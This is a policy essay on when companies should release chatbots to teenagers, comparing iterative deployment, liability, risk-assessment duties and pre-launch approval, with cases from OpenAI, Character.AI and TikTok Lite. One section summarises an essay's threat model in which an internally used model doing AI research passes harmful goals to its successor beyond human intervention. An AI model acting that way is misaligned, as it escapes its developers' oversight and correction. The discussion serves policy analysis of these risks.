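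In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls OpenAI's fear about releasing GPT-2 a "misplaced worry" that led the company to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, disputes this history. Fortune (2025) reported that when the company gave a similar account in 2025, he accused it of rewriting the story "in a concerning way". He maintained that the GPT-2 release had itself been iterative. The record supports him, since OpenAI started with small versions, consulted outside researchers and made a fresh decision at each step. Three years later, by contrast, it opened ChatGPT to the general public all at once.

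OpenAI has better evidence from GPT-3, which it began offering to developers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had therefore limited how much text the model could write at a time. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, including some who advertised dubious medical products or role-played racist fantasies. A pilot study then showed that the length limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules.

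Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a medical example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use, among other clues, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. But some of the failures they cite could have been found without real users. Apparently nobody had tested Google's image generator on historical figures, which would have taken a few minutes.

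OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company expects AI to improve gradually, so that developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer and society has time to adapt. It also accepts that some future models may be safe to release only to trusted users. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

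Critics reply that the company is experimenting on people who never agreed to take part. A university researcher who wanted to know whether a chatbot makes 13-year-olds dependent on it would normally need approval from an ethics committee, permission from the parents and the children's own agreement, while a company can find out by launching the chatbot.

Adults at least accept the terms of service, though that is weak consent. Facebook relied on it in 2012, when it altered what about 689,000 users saw for a week to test whether other people's moods would affect theirs. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about the lack of informed consent. Children generally can't give such consent for themselves, and a 10-year-old who gives a false date of birth doesn't have a parent's consent either.

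This objection can go too far. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often disapprove of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. A company that launches a chatbot and never studies its effects exposes children to the same dangers as one that does study them, and learns nothing. The company does wrong when it exposes children to a serious risk that it could have investigated in another way.

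A developer could start an early release with adult volunteers, much as OpenAI first gave GPT-3 to a small private group, and then admit teenagers whose parents agree. It could decide in advance how much harm would end the trial. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

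### Benefits lost by waiting

Economists have studied the harm from delay most closely in medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had since fallen by more than half. He calculated that the law cost patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions, because they lost more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones.

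Critics of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called the delay in getting new medicines the "drug lag". They argued that it happens because officials have a reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect a public scandal, while patients who die waiting for a good one may never know that it existed.

Later research weakened Peltzman's conclusion. Henry Grabowski and colleagues reported in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had also fallen in Britain, which had no such law at the time, though by less than in the United States. The law was therefore probably responsible for only part of the American decline.

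From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 years lost to drugs later found unsafe. But in the same year Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. Both findings can be true, because extra staff can speed up every review while a deadline makes some reviews worse. A chatbot company can likewise shorten a delay by hiring more testers rather than giving its existing testers less time.

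ITIF, a Washington think tank, makes a similar case about the benefits lost to delay. It points out that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that a chatbot is available when a lonely teenager has nobody else to talk to. Some young people also ask chatbots about sexuality, health or relationships because they don't feel safe raising those subjects at home. These young people would go without that help during a six-week delay.

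How much people lose from a delay depends on what else they can use. Patients lose a great deal when a regulator delays the first treatment for a fatal disease, but much less when it delays the tenth painkiller. In the earlier example, a delay of up to 24 weeks was worth accepting for a chatbot that led 50 young people a week to seek help. If existing chatbots would have helped 40 of those 50 equally well, only 10 people a week would lose out, and the company could wait 120 weeks before the losses outweighed the injuries prevented.

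The benefit can also depend on design work that the company is tempted to skip. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students either an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version or neither while they practised mathematics. Those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with neither, but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. The tutoring version, which used hints prepared with teachers and did not simply give answers, largely prevented that harm, so it would have been worth waiting for with these students.

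The drug lag argument also assumes that an overcautious official controls release, but most AI companies decide for themselves when to launch, and competition pushes them to hurry. The argument would be stronger if every chatbot needed approval from a regulator that nobody held responsible for delays.

Teenagers with no one else to ask are the hardest case, because they may gain the most from a chatbot but are also the least likely to have someone who notices when its advice is wrong.

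### Where teenagers go instead

Teenagers may end up using a careless company's product if a careful company delays its release or bars them. ITIF notes that children often get around bans and can evade time limits by opening extra accounts or borrowing a friend's.

Age checks on pornography sites provide some of the best evidence. David Lang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in American states that had introduced laws requiring these checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits, and its data don't show how many of the people searching were under 18. But the results suggest that strict rules for some sites can send many users to others.

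Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. The following month, eSafety announced that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Around the time the ban began, smaller apps such as Yope and Lemon8 climbed the country's download charts. Neither fact shows how many children moved to smaller apps. One child may have had several of the closed accounts, and a small app needs relatively few new users to rise in the charts.

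A safety rule can reduce total harm even if it drives some teenagers to more dangerous chatbots. Suppose a rule halves the danger to teenagers who stay with a large chatbot, while those who leave go to one three times as dangerous as the large one was before the rule. If 10% leave, total harm still falls by a quarter. If 20% leave, it stays the same, and if more leave, it rises. It therefore matters a great deal whether a safeguard annoys users enough to make them leave. Few teenagers would change chatbots because theirs had stopped giving instructions for self-harm, but many might if it shut down at midnight.

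One answer is to apply the same rules to every service. Platformer reports that Meta, whose full payment under its settlement depends on its rivals accepting comparable terms, has published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to join it. The newsletter compares Meta's position to a prisoner's dilemma, and the two homework companies competing for schools face the same problem. Common rules reduce displacement between large companies, but they are harder to enforce against a small companion app run from abroad.

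### Age checks and lawful information

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objects that protections for teenagers affect everyone. Its main example is Meta's settlement, which it considers a bad deal for users of all ages. EFF (2026) points out that within a year Meta must check the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the states concerned, including adults. New users who haven't had their age checked within 14 days will get a teenager's account, whatever age they give.

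The settlement limits how often a check may mistake a minor for an adult, but sets no limit for the opposite error. If the checks mistook 2% of 100 million adults for minors, two million people would have to appeal. Meta must delete the data it collects for the checks within a "reasonable period", which the agreement doesn't define.

Teenagers lose privacy too. A teenager who wants the limits relaxed has to link her account to a parent's. The parent can then see the usernames of her contacts and of everyone who messages her, and receives a notice if she repeatedly searches for material about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Such a notice could save her life, but a hostile father could also learn from the list of contacts that his daughter has joined a group for gay teenagers.

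EFF also fears that teenagers will lose lawful information. Meta has used its rules on restricted goods to remove posts about abortion medication, and has applied its nudity rules inconsistently to posts about checking for breast and testicular cancer. The states can now enforce the settlement's limits on unsuitable content for ten years, so Meta may remove more than it has to. ITIF expects a similar effect from laws that require online services to prevent loosely defined harms to minors. A company that fears lawsuits could stop its chatbot from discussing eating disorders, even with a girl who wants to recover from one.

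ITIF's alternative is a "child flag" that a parent would set once on the child's phone or computer. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag, and adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag would protect only children whose parents set it, and many parents never set up the controls they already have.

A better reply is to make the product safer for everyone, so that its protections don't depend on knowing who is a child. 5Rights Foundation's *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial* criticises the settlement for relying on restricted access and optional features instead of changing the design that keeps people scrolling. For chatbots, this approach would address much of the worst danger. A 40-year-old who is thinking about suicide needs a safe reply as much as a 14-year-old does. It would not address everything, because adults may reasonably want romantic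 role-play that no company should offer to children.

The privacy objection is also much weaker against testing before release, because adults can write test messages as an imaginary pupil without checking anyone's age or reading anyone's conversations. A company that learns from real use has to look at what real people have typed. People who care a lot about privacy therefore have a reason to prefer longer testing to an early release with close monitoring.

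### The gap between companies and the public

Some people who worry about AI taking control from humans also oppose delays, but for a different reason. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the fact that companies use new models internally before releasing them to the public. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released it to the public four months later.

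If such a model can do AI research by itself, it will help to build its successor. If its goals are harmful, or serve only a few people, it could pass them on. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. Delaying release does not reduce this danger if development continues inside the company. It also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about, so governments react later, outside researchers study weaker models, and a few people hold more power. The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

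The essay also gives serious arguments against early release. Waiting probably reduces the short-term risk that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon. Public release can also speed up the AI race, because competitors can use the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. The essay calls this possibly the biggest drawback of release, and describes its overall conclusion as far from certain.

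A company can also do what the essay recommends. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model in August 2026 while it ran extra tests, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The delay therefore did more than keep a finished model for the company's own use.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic restrictions, but they expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. They want governments to rely mainly on *resilience*, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. For instance, email services can improve their filters, which stop fraudulent emails whether AI or people wrote them. They think limiting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more exposed if one of those companies failed.

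Resilience is a better answer to fraud than to a child's death. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, but a family can't recover from losing a child, even if society can. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow change partly because cautious institutions, such as hospitals and medical regulators, keep untested systems out of dangerous work. No such institution controls a 13-year-old's access to a companion app, which she can download in a minute. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose all rules, however. They write that society "can and must" regulate new uses with serious consequences as they arise, and they doubt that it should let companies rapidly expand experiments on people.

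### A companion app and a new model

A company might want to launch a companion app for 13- to 17-year-olds, using a model that any developer can already rent. The argument about the gap between companies and the public doesn't support releasing the app early, because everyone has access to the model and holding back the app gives nobody a secret advantage. The case for resilience against catastrophes has little to do with the app either. The company could fairly argue that teenagers will use a worse companion while they wait, and that it needs to learn from real users. But it could learn a good deal from adults first, and it would have to show that its app is safer than the ones teenagers already use.

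The arguments for release are stronger when a developer's new model is unusually capable. Outside researchers can find faults that the developer's staff missed, and governments can prepare for abilities they have seen for themselves. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, however, the developer can't learn by trial and error, since one mistake might kill thousands of people. Giving it to selected researchers first would bring some of the benefits, though *Beware delaying public deployment* predicts that this would miss most of them.

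ChatGPT is both kinds of product, because OpenAI puts new models into an app that millions of teenagers use. OpenAI could give a new model to adults and outside researchers as soon as it passed the general tests, and keep teenagers on the previous version until the new one had also passed tests using long conversations with imaginary pupils. Most teenagers would wait a few weeks for the new abilities, but those the software misclassified as adults would get the new model on the first day.

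## Who must show that a product is safe, and when

OpenAI largely decides for itself whether teenagers get a new model on the first day or a few weeks later. Lawmakers can take part of that decision away from companies by specifying who must produce evidence about safety, and when. The table shows four ways to do this. Its last column applies them to the homework company, whose managers want to launch on 1 September although the safety team has recommended a delay.

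| Rule | Who has to show what | What happens on 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promise | The company shows whatever it chooses to | The launch goes ahead |
| Liability after harm | An injured person shows that the product harmed them | The launch goes ahead, but the testers' report may turn up in court |
| Duty to assess | The company shows that it has examined the risks | The launch goes ahead unless a regulator objects |
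| Approval | The company shows an independent evaluator that the chatbot meets a standard | The launch waits until the chatbot passes |

### Voluntary promises

A company can promise to test its products years before a legislature requires it, and can promise things legislators wouldn't think of. It has a reason to keep these promises as long as customers, staff or reporters would notice if it broke them. That reason is weakest when keeping a promise becomes expensive and competitors haven't made the same one.

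In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, but no regulator could fine the company for breaking the pledge. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

A broken promise can have legal consequences if the public relied on it. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states now suing OpenAI allege a false show of safety, and cite an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as part of it. The legal risk makes promises more credible, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise a company to promise less.

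Officials often start by asking companies for promises. Iowa's attorney general joined a letter in December 2025 calling for stronger safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025), and she sued OpenAI ten months later.

### Liability after harm

A company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. It can choose the precautions itself, which is an advantage because it usually knows its product better than any official does.

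The families suing OpenAI rely largely on product liability law. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, who filed suits on 14 October 2026, rely on consumer protection law instead. They mainly have to prove that OpenAI misled people about safety, which is probably easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The states allege that OpenAI knew of dangers through its own staff but still rushed from one model to the next with too little testing. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT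 safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving AI unless developers can show that it is aligned with human values. If a court granted this, it would create its own approval rule.

OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers, who on average spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. The average is a poor measure of how much the teenagers most at risk use it. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on it and one spends eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

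Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Florida added claims of product liability and negligence to its claim of deception. The added claims matter because a company can avoid a charge of deception by making no claims about safety, even if its product's design is defective.

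Establishing liability is slow. Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) describes a family's Texas lawsuit against Character Technologies, which was paused while they went through private arbitration. They won a partial award and then had to ask the judge to restart the case.

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that the threat of damages works poorly on a company that could not pay for all the harm it might do. Suppose a start-up worth $30 million has a 1 in 10 chance of causing $200 million of harm, and could remove the danger for $5 million. The precaution is worthwhile, since it prevents an expected $20 million of harm. But the start-up can lose at most $30 million, so its own expected loss is only $3 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

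### What happened to Character.AI

Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

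The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. Computing cost the company $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month, and its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have been losing money even without the lawsuits.

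At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the Character.ai platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

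The two bids add up to about $52 million, roughly the debt the company reported when it filed for bankruptcy. People with unsettled injury claims are normally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, so there may be little left for them. They will also find it hard to pursue the buyer, because the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) offers the assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", which generally means that the buyer isn't liable for old claims.

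Megan Garcia and the other families who agreed to settle in January were better placed to collect money because they had also sued Google. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google had rehired both of Character.AI's founders. A family hurt by a small company without a rich partner could win its case and collect almost nothing. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer would charge a careless company more and might ask to see its test results before insuring it.

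The sale also raised the question of what would happen to the safeguards. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that forty-two attorneys general objected that the proposed terms did not protect the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They argued that nobody could take over the platform without the protections that state chatbot laws require. Smirks and Pangs was a day old when Character Technologies chose it as the initial bidder, and its financial backer remains confidential.

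The company now says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of anyone under 18. This presumably depends on the ages the company has on record. If so, the buyer would still receive the chats of a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult.

### A duty to assess: TikTok Lite

Under a duty to assess, a company breaks the law if it launches a product without examining the risks, even if nobody has come to harm. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes this duty on very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks it poses, a platform must assess the feature and send the European Commission a report.

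In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in Spain and France. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts, following people and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. The Commission worried that the rewards could stimulate addictive behaviour, particularly in children. TikTok said that only adults could collect rewards and that it limited the points they could earn by watching videos.

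On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok still hadn't delivered it after an extension, so on 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, said he was ready to do so unless TikTok gave "compelling proof of its safety" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). TikTok had two days to argue against suspension. Euronews (2024) reported that it also faced fines of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it was late with the information, plus daily penalties.

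TikTok suspended the rewards itself on 24 April. On 5 August it committed to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch another programme that would get round the withdrawal. The European Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case after 105 days, the first it had closed under the Act (*TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). Eunews (2024) reports that breaking the commitments could cost TikTok up to 6% of its global revenue. TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

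The Commission could act because the report was missing, so it never had to prove that the rewards had made anyone addicted. A family could have sued TikTok only after a child was injured, and the case would have taken years.

But it was an easy case. The rewards were new, optional and available in only two countries, so TikTok gave up little by dropping them. The Commission's investigation of Grok has lasted almost three times as long as this case. A missing report is also easier to deal with than a poor one. If TikTok had submitted a thin report on time, the Commission would have had to argue about its quality, as Britain's data protection regulator did for months with Snap over My AI.

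The duty also does not apply to most companion apps, which have well under 45 million users and may not count as platforms if each user talks only to the chatbot.

### British and Australian duties

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services of any size, but it was written for those on which people share content or search the web. It covers a chatbot if users can share the characters they create, if the chatbot searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that does none of these is largely outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content.

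Services covered by the Act must assess the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risks to children. A company must assess a significant change before making it, but a new service has until three months after launch to complete its first assessment. A companion app could open to teenagers in June and lawfully finish its assessment in September, although it would need a new assessment before adding a voice feature in October. British data protection law, which applied to Snap's My AI, partly makes up for this delay because it allows no such grace period.

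Australia has focused on what children may see. Under industry codes that took effect in March 2026, companion chatbots must keep sexual content and material encouraging suicide, self-harm or disordered eating away from minors, with age checks where necessary. The eSafety Commissioner can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes set the required result and let companies decide how to achieve it. A company that never tests its chatbot risks a fine, but it may not learn that it has broken the rules until a child sees the prohibited material. In 2024 the government also announced plans for a general digital duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

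### Approval before launch

The *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill that any American state could adopt, would go furthest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, published it in July 2026. Under the bill, no company could release a chatbot to the general public, or to any audience likely to include minors, until an independent evaluator had certified it.

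The evaluator would examine five kinds of harm:

- harm to mental health, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, emotional dependence and grooming;
- physical harm, including self-harm, violence and child sexual abuse material;
- misuse of minors' data;
- design unsuited to the user's age, including features that keep children engaged;
- financial exploitation.

Evaluators would have to test with simulated minors of different ages and hold both short and long conversations. They would also try to break the safeguards, separately from the company's own testers. Their reports would be public. A state can't exempt evaluators from federal law on child sexual abuse material, which could make one of these tasks legally difficult.

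A state agency, rather than the company, would choose the evaluator from a list of at least five, and no evaluator could serve the same company for more than two cycles in a row. Companies would pay fees, scaled to their size, into a separate fund that would pay the evaluators. An evaluator would therefore not lose a client by failing a chatbot.

Good evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several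 things at once, it can't show how much the assignment alone achieved.

The model bill would also make companies *strictly liable*. They would have to pay for any injury their chatbot caused a user, even if they had taken all reasonable care and no safer design existed. A certificate would be no defence. This would give companies a reason to keep looking for dangers after certification, but families would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, which is the hardest part of their cases.

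The suggested penalties start at $7,500 for each negligent violation, and each minor affected by a fault in the system would count as a separate violation. A fault that affected 10,000 minors would bring penalties of at least $75 million, more than the combined bids for Character.AI.

The timetable needs work because the agency would have 180 days after the law took effect to write the standards, and no evaluator could certify a new chatbot until it had done so. Companies might therefore be unable to launch new chatbots for six months. Chatbots already in use would be due for evaluation within three months, possibly before the standards existed.

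### Twelve evaluations a year

The model bill would require a new evaluation at least once a year and after any "substantive change", which includes changes to the model, its content policies, filters and data handling. Many chatbots change in one of these ways every month.

Suppose the homework company updates its chatbot monthly, so it needs 12 evaluations a year instead of one, and each evaluation takes six weeks. If every update has to wait for a certificate, each reaches pupils six weeks late, and the company finishes the next version before the evaluator has finished the last. If 60 companies in the state do the same, five evaluators would have to complete 720 evaluations a year, which is 144 each, or almost three a week. With one evaluation per company, each evaluator would complete 12 a year.

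If each evaluation also counted as a cycle, the company would have to change evaluators every two months, and each new one would need to learn how the product works. A rule limited to major updates would be more manageable. GPT-4o had five in its first year, which would have meant an evaluation about every ten weeks.

The bill could do the most harm by delaying repairs. If the company discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous replies to a slang term, its engineers can write a filter in a day. But the bill requires an evaluation for a new filter and has no exception for emergencies. On a strict reading, pupils would keep using the dangerous version for six weeks.

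Medicine regulators solved a similar problem by sorting changes by risk. An American drug company needs prior approval for a major change in how it makes a medicine, but it can report minor changes annually. It can also strengthen a label warning immediately, while the FDA reviews the new wording. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a plan that describes future updates and how the maker will test them. The maker can then make those updates without applying again each time.

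A chatbot law could work the same way. A company would add an urgent filter immediately and have it checked afterwards. For routine updates, it would rerun a fixed set of conversations with imaginary pupils and send the agency the results. It would need a full evaluation once a year, and also whenever those results got worse or it added a feature such as memory or a voice.

Toys are closer to chatbots in price and in the age of their users. In the United States, a maker of children's toys must have an approved laboratory test them before sale, again after a material change and usually at least once a year in between. The model bill sets nearly the same schedule, and toy makers manage to meet theirs. But toys seldom change monthly, and after a change of paint the laboratory may need to test only the paint. Measuring a small part twice also gives the same result, while a chatbot may reply differently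 each time. The toy rules deal with dangers such as choking and lead, so Kumma, the teddy bear that discussed sexual practices with testers, could have passed every required test.

### American chatbot laws in December 2026

American laws on chatbots and children require much less than the model bill. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that some general-purpose chatbots may qualify. The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person. It must also have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually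 explicit images. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made.

People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. But the law does not require a company to check before launch whether its crisis procedure works in a long conversation. A New York law in force since November 2025 is similar.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. A company would have needed extensive testing to be confident that its chatbot met this standard. Newsom feared the bill could end up banning such chatbots for minors altogether. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California measure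 that included independent safety audits.

The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to verify users' ages, and make it a crime to offer chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The bill would remove the most dangerous products from children's reach without testing any of them, and would do little to make a homework chatbot safer. It will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

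| Rule | Status | Must a company test or assess before release? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | No: disclosure, breaks and a crisis procedure |
| New York companion law | In force | No: disclosure and a crisis procedure |
| GUARD Act | Proposed | No: a ban for minors and age checks |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Assess critical new features, on very large platforms only |
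| British Online Safety Act | In force | Assess significant changes to services within the Act |
| Australian codes | In force | Mainly a duty to keep harmful material from minors |
| *Safe AI for Kids Act* | Model bill | Yes: independent tests and a certificate |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain, among other things, how they test for harm before and after release. Such an inquiry can uncover hidden test results, but it doesn't require anyone to run tests. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law.

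Companies and the Trump administration have argued that AI needs one set of national rules. An early version of the 2025 federal budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but Congress removed that provision, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. When the idea returned that autumn, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but leave those on child safety in place. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the attorneys general were still relying on state chatbot laws in November 2026, when they objected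 to the sale of Character.AI.

The companies have a point about duplicated work. If ten states adopted the model bill unchanged, the homework company could need 120 evaluations a year. A single national evaluation would remove most of that work and protect children in every state. A federal law that overrode state laws and required no testing would also remove the work, but a teenager in California could lose even the crisis procedure.
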